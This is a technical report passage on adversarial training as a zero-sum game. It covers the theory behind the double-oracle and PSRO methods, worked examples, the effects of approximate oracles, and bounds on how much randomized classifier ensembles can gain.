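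Yet this game has a pure equilibrium with a robust classifier. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so that the feature carries no information on average, and the classifier gives all such features zero weight. Neither player then has a reason to change, since shifting the ignored features by a different amount would not affect the classifier. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier. Because the attacker's shifts to the ignored features don't increase the classifier's loss, a penalty on moving points would remove them, much as it removed the equilibrium between the two bell curves.

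Balcan and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with one feature that agrees with the label $y$ 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with mean $0.01y$ and standard deviation 0.01. The attacker could change each feature by up to 0.02. Together, the weak features predict the label almost perfectly on clean data. When $y = 1$, their sum has a mean of about 20 and a standard deviation of about 0.45, but the attacker can move the mean to about −20. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The researchers also trained a classifier by putting the formula for the worst perturbation of a linear classifier into the training objective, so that the attack changes along with the weights during each update. This classifier had 70% clean and robust accuracy, which is the most that the single robust feature allows.

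On real data the difference was smaller but still clear. For a linear classifier separating the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, the direct method had a robust accuracy of about 80% after ten rounds at a budget of 64/255, against 20% for alternating training. At 96/255 the figures were around 50% and 0%, and at 128/255 both methods fell to 0%.

How far this applies to ordinary adversarial training depends on how completely the classifier adapts between attacks. In the MNIST experiment, each round consisted of five gradient steps against a fixed set of adversarial examples. When Balcan and colleagues cut this to one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and three steps lowered it by almost 20. Standard adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, computes new adversarial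 examples after every gradient step, so it is closer to the one-step case. The result is therefore a concern mainly for methods that train a classifier fully against the latest attack and then discard that attack. Keeping the old attacks helps in this model, because if the attacker plays the two opposite shifts of the weak feature in a ratio of three to one, the feature's mean is zero again and the classifier's best response is to ignore the feature.

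## Theorems on the double-oracle method

The double-oracle method keeps all the strategies that either side has found and solves a small game to decide how often to use each one, whereas alternating training discards every attack except the latest. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places hidden sensors. The robot's paths are the rows of a payoff table and the sensor placements are the columns. There are far too many paths to list, but finding the best path against any fixed mixture of placements is an ordinary shortest-path problem.

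The method works for any finite game in which each side can compute a best response to a fixed mixture. In adversarial training, the classifier's oracle trains a network on images altered by attacks drawn from the attacker's mixture. For each image, the attacker's oracle searches for the single perturbation most likely to fool a network drawn from the classifier's mixture.

### The algorithm

Let $A$ be the full table of error rates $a_{ij}$, with a row for every classifier and a column for every attack. The method starts with a short list $I$ of classifiers and a short list $J$ of attacks, which may have just one member each. A round goes as follows:

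1. Solve the restricted game, whose table has only the rows in $I$ and the columns in $J$. This gives a meta-strategy $p$ for the classifier side and $q$ for the attacker.
2. Call the classifier's oracle, which finds the classifier with the lowest error against $q$ among all the rows of $A$. Call this error $\underline{v}$.
3. Call the attacker's oracle, which finds the attack with the highest error against $p$ among all the columns of $A$. Call this error $\overline{v}$.
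4. If $\overline{v}-\underline{v}$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\tau$, stop and return $p$ and $q$. Otherwise add the two best responses to the lists and begin the next round.

The first step is a pair of linear programs. The classifier side solves the program given earlier, with only the rows in $I$ and the columns in $J$, and the attacker solves the dual,

$$\max_{q,\,w}\; w \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\in J} a_{ij}\,q_j\ge w \ \text{ for all } i\in I,\quad \sum_{j\in J}q_j=1,\quad q\ge 0 .$$

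Both programs have the same optimal value $v_{\text{r}}$, the value of the restricted game. They are small, and the oracles take most of the running time. In the robot experiments, the path-finding oracle took at least 90% of it.

### Why it stops at an equilibrium

In every round, the two best responses bracket the unknown value $v$ of the full game. If the attacker committed to $q$, no classifier could have an error below $\underline{v}$, so the value is at least $\underline{v}$. If the classifier side committed to $p$, no attack could achieve more than $\overline{v}$, so the value is at most $\overline{v}$. Therefore

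$$\underline{v}\;\le\; v\;\le\;\overline{v}.$$

The width of the bracket, $\overline{v}-\underline{v}$, is the exploitability of the pair $(p,q)$. The restricted value $v_{\text{r}}$ also lies in the bracket, because an oracle that searches the whole table does at least as well as the best strategy on the list. It can be above or below $v$, since both lists are incomplete.

If the width is zero, $p$ and $q$ form an equilibrium of the full game. Their expected error is $v_{\text{r}}$, which equals both $\underline{v}$ and $\overline{v}$, so neither player can improve on it.

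It remains to show that the method stops when the game is finite. If the tolerance is zero and the method doesn't stop in a given round, then either $\overline{v}>v_{\text{r}}$ or $\underline{v}<v_{\text{r}}$. If $\overline{v}>v_{\text{r}}$, the attacker's best response isn't in $J$, because every attack in $J$ achieves at most $v_{\text{r}}$ against $p$. If $\underline{v}<v_{\text{r}}$, the classifier's best response isn't in $I$, by the symmetric argument. So every round except the last adds at least one new strategy. With $m$ classifiers and $n$ attacks, the method stops after at most $m+n-1$ rounds.

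The double-oracle method may list the whole payoff table before it stops, in which case solving the full game directly would have been quicker. McMahan and colleagues found that this didn't happen in their problem. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 sensor placements, the method took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while a linear program for the full game took 104.2 seconds. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, it took 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds, while the linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

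The game between image classifiers and attackers is technically finite too, because computers store pixels and weights with limited precision. Each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 settings within a budget of 8/255, which allows up to $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, perturbations of a single image. The proof therefore applies, but its limit on the number of rounds is too large to be useful.

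### Three rounds of the two-classifier game

The earlier game with $f_1$ and $f_2$ is small enough to follow the double-oracle method until it stops. This example was calculated for this report and is not a published result. Half of the data is at 0 with label −1, the rest is split evenly between −1 and 1 with label +1, and the attacker can move each point by at most 1. The classifier's list starts with $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the attacker's list starts with the attacks R and L. The oracles may use any classifier and any attack on the three positions.

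In round 1, both sides mix evenly and the restricted value is 3/4. No attack does better than 3/4 against the classifier's mixture, but the classifier's oracle finds a perfect reply to the attacker's mixture. Both R and L move the points labelled +1 to position 0 and the point labelled −1 to one of the ends, so a classifier $f_3$ that predicts (−, +, −) at the three positions gets all of them right.

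In round 2, the classifier side therefore plays only $f_3$, and the restricted value is 0. But $f_3$ is wrong about every input that the attacker leaves alone. The attacker's oracle finds the attack N, "move nothing", which has an error of 1 against $f_3$. Round 3 then has this table:

| | R | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier plays each row with probability 1/3, and the attacker plays R, L and N with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Every row and every column then gives an error of 1/2.

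Neither oracle can improve on this. At each of the three positions, exactly one of the three classifiers predicts +, so the random classifier predicts + with probability 1/3 wherever the attacker moves a point, and its error is always $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12$. The attacker's mixture places the two labels equally often at every position, so every classifier has an error of 1/2 against it.

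| Round | Restricted value | $\underline{v}$ | $\overline{v}$ | Exploitability | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | $f_3$ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | N |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | nothing |

Exploitability rises before it falls. Stopping after round 2 would give a classifier with adversarial risk 1, which is worse than the mixture from round 1. A run with a limited number of rounds should therefore return the mixture with the lowest $\overline{v}$ so far, not the latest one.

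In round 2, the classifier's list already held $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, whose even mixture is optimal. But the attacker's list lacked N, so the restricted table gave no reason to choose that mixture. If the attacker's list had included N from the start, the method would have finished in round 2. Putting the unaltered data on the attacker's list at the start is an easy precaution.

The constant classifier that always predicts + also has a risk of exactly 1/2, as expected from the earlier theorem for two classes. The method never found this classifier because $f_3$ was the only perfect reply to R and L. The method finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the simplest one.

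### How many rounds it can take

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough, even in games too large to enumerate. They also prove that some games require far more. In one of their games, each player names a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name $n-1$. But if the largest number on the lists is $M$, a best response never exceeds $M+1$, because a larger number gives up the chance to win two points. The largest number on the lists therefore rises by at most one per round, and from a random start the method needs a number of rounds proportional to $n$.

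The players can enter their numbers as $k$ binary digits, which gives $n=2^k$ strategies in a game with only about $k$ states. The number of rounds is then exponential in the size of the game's description. Zhang and Sandholm give five such results. In the table, a game is fully observable if both players see its state, and tree-form if each state can be reached in only one way. "Worst case" means that an opponent of the algorithm always picks the option that delays the algorithm most.

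| Type of game | Strategies each player needs at equilibrium | Start | Ties | Tolerances covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, fully observable | exponentially many | any | any | exponentially small |
| Zero-sum, partially observable | 1 | random | never arise | up to a constant |
| Zero-sum, fully observable | 1 | random | worst-case best responses | up to a constant |
| Not zero-sum, tree-form, partially observable | 1 | worst case | worst-case equilibria | up to order $1/k$ |
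| Zero-sum, tree-form, fully observable | 2 | worst case | worst-case equilibria and best responses | up to order $1/k$ |

These constructions rule out a general guarantee that the method is fast, but none is a classification game, so they don't show that it is slow for image classifiers. Adding a best response only when it improves the payoff by some minimum amount avoids the slowdown in the last row, but not in the other four.

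The first row comes from a guessing game in which one player picks a string of $k$ bits and the other wins by naming the same string. A similar classification game is the earlier example of a single data point and linear classifiers whose boundaries lie at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from it. A different perturbation defeats each classifier, so an even mixture of $t$ of them has adversarial risk $1/t$. The method therefore never reaches the game's value of 0, and it needs 100 classifiers to reduce the risk to 1%.

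Choosing the mixture differently doesn't remove the worst case. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that for every rule that computes the mixture from the restricted table alone, and every $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies per player in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or adds every strategy first, even with exact oracles. They also show that some of these games have an equilibrium using only $S$ strategies, and that a mixture chosen with knowledge of the full table would reach an equilibrium in them within $S+2$ rounds. So the delay comes from information missing from the restricted table. The small example had the same problem in round 2, when the table contained no attack that $f_3$ failed on.

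### Infinitely many strategies

The termination proof counts strategies, so it applies only to games with finitely many. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) proved in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that the method still works if both strategy sets are compact, each in a finite-dimensional space, and the payoff is continuous. With a positive tolerance, it stops after finitely many rounds at an approximate equilibrium that mixes finitely many strategies. With zero tolerance, it may run forever, but its mixtures then have convergent subsequences, and the limit of each is an equilibrium.

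This is because any infinite set of strategies in a compact set contains strategies that are arbitrarily close to each other. When a new best response is very close to a strategy already on the list, the two have nearly the same payoff by continuity. The old strategy was already available when the restricted equilibrium was computed, so switching to the new one can gain very little.

The same idea gives a rough limit on the number of rounds. Suppose moving a strategy by a distance $d$ changes the payoff by at most $Kd$. In each round before the last, the exploitability exceeds $\tau$, so at least one of the new strategies beats $v_{\text{r}}$ by more than $\tau/2$. That strategy must be more than $\tau/(2K)$ away from every strategy on its side's list. Only finitely many points with this spacing fit into a bounded set, but their number grows exponentially with the dimension. A perturbation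 of one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and a network can have millions of weights.

Experiments with small games are consistent with this. Adam and colleagues tested games with one-dimensional strategies and a game in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. Their oracles searched a fine grid or solved an integer program, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the game's value closed quickly. Kroupa and Votroubek extended the method beyond two-player zero-sum games in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021). *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024) quotes them as saying that their method "converges fast when the dimensions of strategy spaces are small".

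The theorem covers adversarial training with cross-entropy as the payoff if the training set is finite and the weights are bounded, because cross-entropy is continuous in the weights and the pixels for the usual kinds of network. It also allows the classifier to choose among finitely many architectures, since a finite union of compact sets is compact. The theorem doesn't cover the error rate, which jumps when an input crosses a decision boundary, and an equilibrium for cross-entropy isn't necessarily one for the error rate.

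### Learned oracles and other ways of weighting old strategies

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which replace the exact oracle with a trained neural network. A policy is a rule for acting in a game with many moves. In each round, the method trains a new policy over many games against opponents drawn from the current meta-strategy. It then adds the policy to the list and estimates the missing payoffs by simulation. Training a network on images altered by a mixture of attacks is the same scheme, with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

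PSRO allows any rule for weighting the old strategies, and several older methods are special cases. Putting all the weight on the opponent's latest strategy gives alternating best responses, and using the equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a best response to an equilibrium mixture may fail in situations the mixture never produces. The classifier $f_3$ is an extreme case, since it is perfect against R and L but wrong about every unaltered input. Lanctot and colleagues propose giving every strategy on the list some minimum probability, which helps only if the strategy that causes the failure is already on the list.

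Fictitious play responds to the plain average of the opponent's past strategies and needs no linear program. Its averages converge to an equilibrium in finite zero-sum games, but the speed is hard to analyse. Karlin's conjecture concerns whether it is always polynomial in the number of strategies, which Zhang and Sandholm described as one of the oldest open problems in game theory. In the experiments by Adam and colleagues, fictitious play was much slower than double oracle. No-regret learning gradually shifts probability towards strategies that have done well. The standard version, Hedge, reaches exploitability $\tau$ in a number of rounds of order $(\log n)/\tau^2$, where $n$ is the larger number of pure strategies. That is exponentially better than the worst case for double oracle, but Hedge must keep a weight for every strategy, including those double oracle would never list. Lanctot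 and colleagues combined Hedge with double oracle by using Hedge to compute the mixture over the strategies found so far.

### What survives when the oracles are approximate

With real networks, neither oracle is exact. Suppose the classifier's oracle finds a network with error $\underline{v}'$ against $q$, when the best possible is $\underline{v}$. Call the difference $s_C=\underline{v}'-\underline{v}$ its shortfall. Suppose the attacker's oracle achieves $\overline{v}'$ against $p$, when the best possible is $\overline{v}$, and call its shortfall $s_A=\overline{v}-\overline{v}'$. Neither shortfall can be negative. If the method stops because the measured gap $\overline{v}'-\underline{v}'$ is at most $\tau$, the true exploitability is

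$$\overline{v}-\underline{v}\;=\;(\overline{v}'-\underline{v}')+s_A+s_C\;\le\;\tau+s_A+s_C .$$

*Online Double Oracle* (2021) contains a closely related lemma. If every response is within $\epsilon$ of the best, the method ends at a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own strategy.

In a finite game, the method still terminates if each oracle compares its new strategy with those on its list and returns the best. If the measured gap is positive, at least one returned strategy is then better than everything on its list, and therefore new. Without that comparison, a poorly trained response can be worse than the existing ones, and the measured gap can be negative.

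A weak oracle makes the method stop sooner. Suppose that in round 2 of the example the attacker's oracle can return only R and L. It finds no attack that fools $f_3$, so the measured gap is 0 and the method reports an equilibrium with value 0. The true exploitability is 1, all of it from the attacker's shortfall. A run that converges quickly may therefore have found an equilibrium, or it may just have used a weak attack.

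The attacker's shortfall matters more to the person deploying the classifier, because the adversarial risk of the mixture is $\overline{v}=\overline{v}'+s_A$, which doesn't include the classifier's shortfall $s_C$. A large $s_C$ only means that a better mixture may exist. Since an error rate can't be negative, $s_C\le\underline{v}'$. For example, if training reaches an error of 3% against the attacker's mixture, $s_C$ is at most three percentage points.

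A gradient attack has no comparable limit on its shortfall. Computing the shortfall requires $\overline{v}$, the result of the best attack in the whole budget, and PGD can miss that attack even after many restarts. PGD also tries to maximize a surrogate loss, because the error rate is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient. Even the perturbation that maximizes the surrogate may not fool the largest share of the mixture. The only certain bound is $s_A\le 1-\overline{v}'$, so a measured error of 40% allows a shortfall of up to 60 percentage points.

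A verified bound would solve this problem. Verification methods try to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a network's answer on a given input. If such proofs show that the mixture's risk is at most $V$ under every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented, then $s_A\le V-\overline{v}'$.

Verifying each network separately is not enough to bound the risk of a mixture usefully. The attacker can defeat each of $f_1$ and $f_2$ on every input, so separate proofs give no bound below 1 for their even mixture, whose true risk is 3/4. The difference is the average matching penny gap, which is the whole benefit of mixing. A tighter bound requires a proof that no single perturbation fools the networks at the same time.

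Measuring payoffs on a sample adds another error. If every measured error rate is within $\eta$ of the true one, the bound on exploitability grows by $2\eta$. With 10,000 test images and an error rate near 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point, so this is usually a minor problem unless each payoff requires expensive simulation. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) plans ranger patrols against poachers, whose behaviour a generative model predicts with some error. Its double-oracle loop estimates payoffs from samples. If the number of samples grows fast enough from round to round, the loop stops at a $4\epsilon$-equilibrium with any chosen probability below 1.

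The experiments in that work used a fixed 500 samples and a capped number of rounds, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The double-oracle plans still had much lower regret than plans from alternating optimisation with random restarts. Regret there is the loss compared with the best patrol against the poachers' actual behaviour, which differs from exploitability.

### Discarding old strategies

Each round can add another network to store and test. Dropping the networks that the meta-strategy doesn't use would reduce storage and testing, but the termination proof would no longer hold, because it assumes that the lists only grow.

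The small example shows how dropping unused strategies can go wrong. In round 2, $f_1$ and $f_2$ have zero weight, and $f_3$ beats both of them against every attack on the list. Yet the final equilibrium uses $f_1$ and $f_2$ a third of the time each. Suppose both sides drop their unused strategies after every round, starting with round 2. The classifier side is left with $f_3$, and the attacker switches to N. The classifier's oracle replies with $f_4=$ (+, −, +), which is right about all unaltered inputs, and $f_3$ soon drops out. The attacker replies to $f_4$ with R, which fools it on every input. The best response to R is $f_3$ again, and the attacker goes back to N. Pruning has turned the method into alternating best responses, and its exploitability stays at 1 forever.

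Pruning is safer when one player's list is complete from the start. McMahan and colleagues describe this version, which needs an oracle for only the other player. If the list of attacks is complete, adding a classifier can't raise the restricted value, and removing an unused classifier leaves it unchanged. The method can therefore cycle only if ties hold the value constant. When both lists grow, the restricted value can rise or fall (3/4, 0 and 1/2 in the example), so it doesn't measure progress.

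One way to restore the proof is to prune only after the lowest exploitability so far has fallen by some fixed amount. Such a drop can happen only finitely often, so the original argument applies after the last pruning. A fixed cap on the number of networks can prevent the method from reaching an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors needs all three strategies, so a player limited to two can't reach it.

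### Measurements with trained oracles

Researchers commonly report exploitability for loops with learned oracles, but calculating it exactly in large games takes a lot of computation. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) train attackers and defenders of computer networks with up to 10,000 devices. To reduce computation, their oracle considers only a few devices at each step (four in the largest network). They prove that the resulting shortfall is at most $\Delta_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, ignoring all other errors in training. Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest loss that leaving out the other devices can cause in a single step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. They set $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound is $100\Delta_{\max}$, but they don't measure $\Delta_{\max}$.

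They ran the method for 10 to 15 rounds. On 1,000 devices, they take the levelling off of the two players' average payoff after about three rounds as a sign of convergence. The curve would look the same if the oracles had stopped finding improvements. In a strictly zero-sum game, the two players' average payoff is always zero, so it can't measure the distance from equilibrium.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, measured exploitability more directly, in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. Throwing at random is an equilibrium strategy and loses nothing on average to any opponent. They tested each final mixture against 43 hand-written programs and recorded its average loss to the most damaging one:

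| Oracle | Loss to the worst of 43 opponents |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 423 |
| Language model writing a program in one attempt | 67 |
| Language model revising its program after feedback | 32 to 38 |
| Evolutionary search over programs by a language model | 25 |

The standard loop with neural-network oracles produced a mixture far more exploitable than random play. The outer loop was essentially the same in all four cases, which suggests that the oracle caused most of the difference in exploitability. The language-model versions vary too much between runs to rank with confidence (the figure of 25 has a reported spread of ±20). All these numbers are lower bounds on the true exploitability, since a better opponent may exist outside the 43. Robust accuracy under a fixed set of attacks has the same limitation.

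Zhang, Yang and colleagues measure the quality of the list separately from the quality of the mixture. Their measure, population exploitability, is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the listed strategies can achieve. In round 2 of the small example, it would show that the classifier's list was already good enough. In 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, they estimated that population exploitability for PSRO with equilibrium mixtures fell from 0.579 after 19.2 million steps of play to 0.188 after 134.4 million, and was 0.193 after 153.6 million.

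Their own method trains responses to several different mixtures and keeps the one that most reduces the estimated population exploitability. It reached an exploitability of 0.046 with the same amount of play. In ablations on smaller games, choosing a candidate at random instead was one of the two most harmful changes. Training for diversity alone was less effective, with final values between 0.149 and 0.309.

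These figures also depend on a trained opponent. Adding strategies can't raise the true population exploitability, because every old mixture is still available. Yet the estimate for their method rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, so the estimation errors are comparable in size to the final value.

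## Theorems on how much a mixture of given classifiers can gain

When a double-oracle run ends, the classifier player has a finite list of trained networks and can choose only how often to draw each one. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out how much this choice can achieve. Their theorems hold for any classifiers and any closed and bounded set of perturbations.

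A player who may use any classifier never needs to randomise when there are only two classes. With many classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues constructed data on which randomising lowers the best possible risk by almost 1/2. But when the player is limited to a fixed list, the gain depends on how the classifiers on it fail, whatever the number of classes.

### Which classifiers each perturbation fools

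Suppose there are $M$ classifiers and the classifier side draws number $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. For a given input, the only thing that matters about a perturbation is which classifiers it fools. If it fools the set $F$, the mixture errs with probability $\sum_{i\in F}\alpha_i$. There are at most $2^M$ such sets, however many perturbations the budget allows. Let $\mathcal{F}(x,y)$ be the list of sets that the attacker can achieve at the input $(x,y)$. The adversarial risk of the mixture is then

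$$\eta(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{F\in\mathcal{F}(x,y)}\ \sum_{i\in F}\alpha_i\Big].$$

The list $\mathcal{F}(x,y)$ doesn't depend on $\alpha$, and each sum is linear in $\alpha$. The maximum of several linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, and averaging over inputs preserves both properties, so $\eta$ is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the drawing probabilities. Every local minimum is therefore global, and at least one minimum lies at a corner where linear pieces meet or at the edge of the allowed range, which leaves finitely many candidates to check.

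### Two classifiers

With two classifiers there are only five kinds of input. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of drawing $f_1$.

| Share of inputs | What the attacker can do | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | fool either classifier, but not both with the same perturbation | $\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)$ |
| $s$ | fool both with one perturbation | $1$ |
| $a$ | fool only $f_1$ | $\alpha$ |
| $b$ | fool only $f_2$ | $1-\alpha$ |
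| the rest | fool neither | $0$ |

The individual risks are $\eta_1=p+s+a$ and $\eta_2=p+s+b$, so $a-b=\eta_1-\eta_2$. The risk of the mixture is

$$\eta(\alpha)=p\,\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+s+a\,\alpha+b\,(1-\alpha).$$

Its slope is $\eta_1-\eta_2-p$ to the left of $\alpha=1/2$ and $\eta_1-\eta_2+p$ to the right. If $p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$, the risk falls until $\alpha=1/2$ and rises afterwards, so the even mixture is the unique optimum and has risk

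$$\eta\big(\tfrac12\big)=\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-p}{2}.$$

Otherwise the slope never changes from negative to positive, and no mixture beats the better classifier alone. The classifier side therefore only has to compare the even mixture with the better classifier.

For example, let $\eta_1=\eta_2=0.5$ and $p=0.2$. The even mixture has a risk of 0.4. If the second classifier had a risk of 0.65, the mixture would have a risk of 0.475. At 0.7, the mixture's risk would be 0.5, the same as the first classifier's.

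Now let $\eta_1=0.5$ and $\eta_2=1$. Mixing these two classifiers would help only if $p>0.5$, which is impossible because $p$ includes only inputs on which the attacker can fool $f_1$. In general, a second classifier doesn't help if its risk is at least twice that of the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that this applies to boosted adversarial training, the two-network method of Pinot and colleagues, because its second network has a risk of 1.

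Pinot and colleagues proved that adding a second classifier can help, but their theorem assumes that the attacker is penalized for each input it perturbs. Without that penalty, weaknesses unique to $f_2$ add $b(1-\alpha)$ to the mixture's adversarial risk.

A mixture of the two networks can gain only if there are inputs on which both are vulnerable, but to different perturbations. If instead $f_1$ is vulnerable on one half of the data and $f_2$ on the other half, then $p=0$ and every mixture has a risk of 0.5. The average matching penny gap of the even mixture is $p/2$. Here, the general condition of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues for a mixture to beat its best member reduces to $p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$.

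### Three classifiers

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for three classifiers, an optimal mixture can always be found among ten candidates: the three single classifiers, the three even pairs, the even mixture of all three, and the three mixtures with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The last three arise because one perturbation may fool both $f_2$ and $f_3$ while another fools only $f_1$, which puts a kink in the adversarial risk where $\alpha_1=\alpha_2+\alpha_3$.

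Uneven weights can lower the risk when even weights do not. Suppose that on half of the inputs the attacker can fool either $f_1$ alone or $f_2$ and $f_3$ together, and that on the other half the attacker can fool $f_2$ or $f_3$ but not both, and never $f_1$. The risks are then 1/2 for $f_1$ and 1 for each of the others. Using $f_1$ alone, drawing evenly from $f_1$ and $f_2$, and drawing evenly from all three each give a risk of 1/2. With weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the error probability is 1/2 on the first half and 1/4 on the second, so the risk is 3/8. Mixing $f_1$ with only one classifier of risk 1 can never reduce the risk below that of $f_1$.

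### Bounds for any number of classifiers

The number of candidate mixtures soon becomes too large to list, but the individual risks still give limits. If the classifiers are in order of risk, $0<\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, then every mixture satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;\eta(\alpha)\;\le\;\eta_M .$$

The upper bound follows from convexity. A mixture's risk is at most the average of its members' risks, weighted by the probability of drawing each member, and so at most the risk of its worst member.

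Averaging the members' outputs comes with no such guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two linear classifiers whose scores for class 1 are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and two inputs of class 1 at $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Each classifier gets one of the inputs right, with enough margin to withstand a small attack. The average score is $x_1$, which is negative at both points, so the averaged classifier gets both wrong. If the inputs are equally likely, its risk is 1, while each member and every mixture has a risk of 1/2. (The rule "answer 1 if either member does" has a risk of 0. The earlier theorem promised that some vote would match the mixture, but averaged scores are not a vote.)

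The lower bound has a proof that is shorter than the published one. Let $c$ be the smallest of the ratios $\eta_k/k$, so that $\eta_k\ge ck$ for every $k$. Suppose the attacker fools only one classifier per input, namely the one with the highest drawing probability among those vulnerable there. For any threshold $t$, let $n(t)$ be the number of classifiers with a drawing probability above $t$. When $n(t)$ isn't zero, at least one of them has a risk of $\eta_{n(t)}$ or more, so the attacker achieves an error probability above $t$ on at least a share $c\,n(t)$ of the inputs. Integrating over $t$ gives the average error probability, which is therefore at least

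$$c\int_0^1 n(t)\,dt \;=\; c\sum_i\alpha_i \;=\; c .$$

No better bound is possible from the individual risks alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct classifiers that attain this bound, where each classifier has a single perturbation that fools it and none of the others.

For four classifiers with a risk of 0.5 each, the bound is $0.5/4=0.125$. A mixture can reach it only if all four classifiers are vulnerable on the same half of the inputs and no perturbation fools more than one of them. Choosing each classifier with probability 1/4 then gives an error probability of 1/4 on that half and zero on the other half.

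### Why real networks stay far from the bound

Dbouk and Shanbhag also measured such a case by adversarially training four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. At a budget of 8/255, the networks' measured risks were between 51.2% and 51.8%. The lower bound on the risk of a mixture of the four is 12.9%, but the even mixture had a measured risk of 48.6%, only 2.8 percentage points below the members' average.

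The reason is transfer, meaning that a perturbation that fools one network often fools the others too. In an even mixture of four networks, the matching penny gap at any input is a multiple of 1/4. Its measured average is 0.028, so it can be positive on at most about 11% of the images. At least one network was vulnerable on at least about 52% of the images. The gap is therefore zero on at least 78% of the vulnerable images, which means that a single perturbation fools every network that the attacker could fool separately.

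Networks with different architectures can also share weaknesses that attacks on a single network may not reveal. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, attacked five conventionally trained networks of different designs on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. Perturbations made for a single network fooled all five on at most one image, whichever network they chose. Optimising one perturbation per image against all five together fooled them all on 64 images.

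So if perturbations made for one network fail on another, that is only weak evidence that $p$ is large. An input counts towards $p$ only if no shared perturbation exists within the budget, and an attacker who knows the whole list will look for one.

### Finding the best drawing probabilities

For more than three classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag compute the drawing probabilities with a subgradient method. A subgradient replaces the gradient at kinks, where a convex function has no unique slope. Starting from an even mixture, round $t$ goes as follows:

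1. Attack every training input with the current $\alpha$ and record which classifiers each perturbation fools.
2. Let $g_i$ be the share of inputs on which classifier $i$ fails. The current risk is $\sum_i\alpha_i g_i$.
3. Subtract $(a/t)\,g$ from $\alpha$, where $a$ is a fixed step size, and move to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

The method returns the mixture with the lowest risk found in any round. The vector $g$ is a subgradient because the attacker could use the same perturbations against any other mixture $\alpha'$, so the risk of $\alpha'$ is at least $\sum_i\alpha'_i g_i$.

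The three-classifier example shows the effect of one step. At the even mixture, the attacker fools $f_2$ and $f_3$ together on the first half of the inputs. On the second half, fooling $f_2$ raises the risk as much as fooling $f_3$, so suppose the attacker picks $f_2$. Then $g=(0,\,1,\,0.5)$. A step with $a=1/4$ changes the probabilities to about $(0.46,\,0.21,\,0.33)$ and lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.4375.

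With exact attacks, the best risk found after $T$ rounds exceeds the optimum $\eta(\alpha^*)$ on the training set by at most

$$\frac{\|\alpha^{(1)}-\alpha^*\|^2+M a^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}t^{-2}}{2a\sum_{t=1}^{T}t^{-1}} .$$

This goes to zero, but very slowly, because the sum in the denominator grows only like $\ln T$. For four classifiers with equal starting weights, guaranteeing a risk within one percentage point of the optimum would take about $10^{96}$ rounds, even with the best choice of $a$. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran ten rounds at a time during training. Since the list of classifiers is complete, the one-sided double-oracle method is an alternative. With exact attacks, it reaches the optimum in finitely many rounds.

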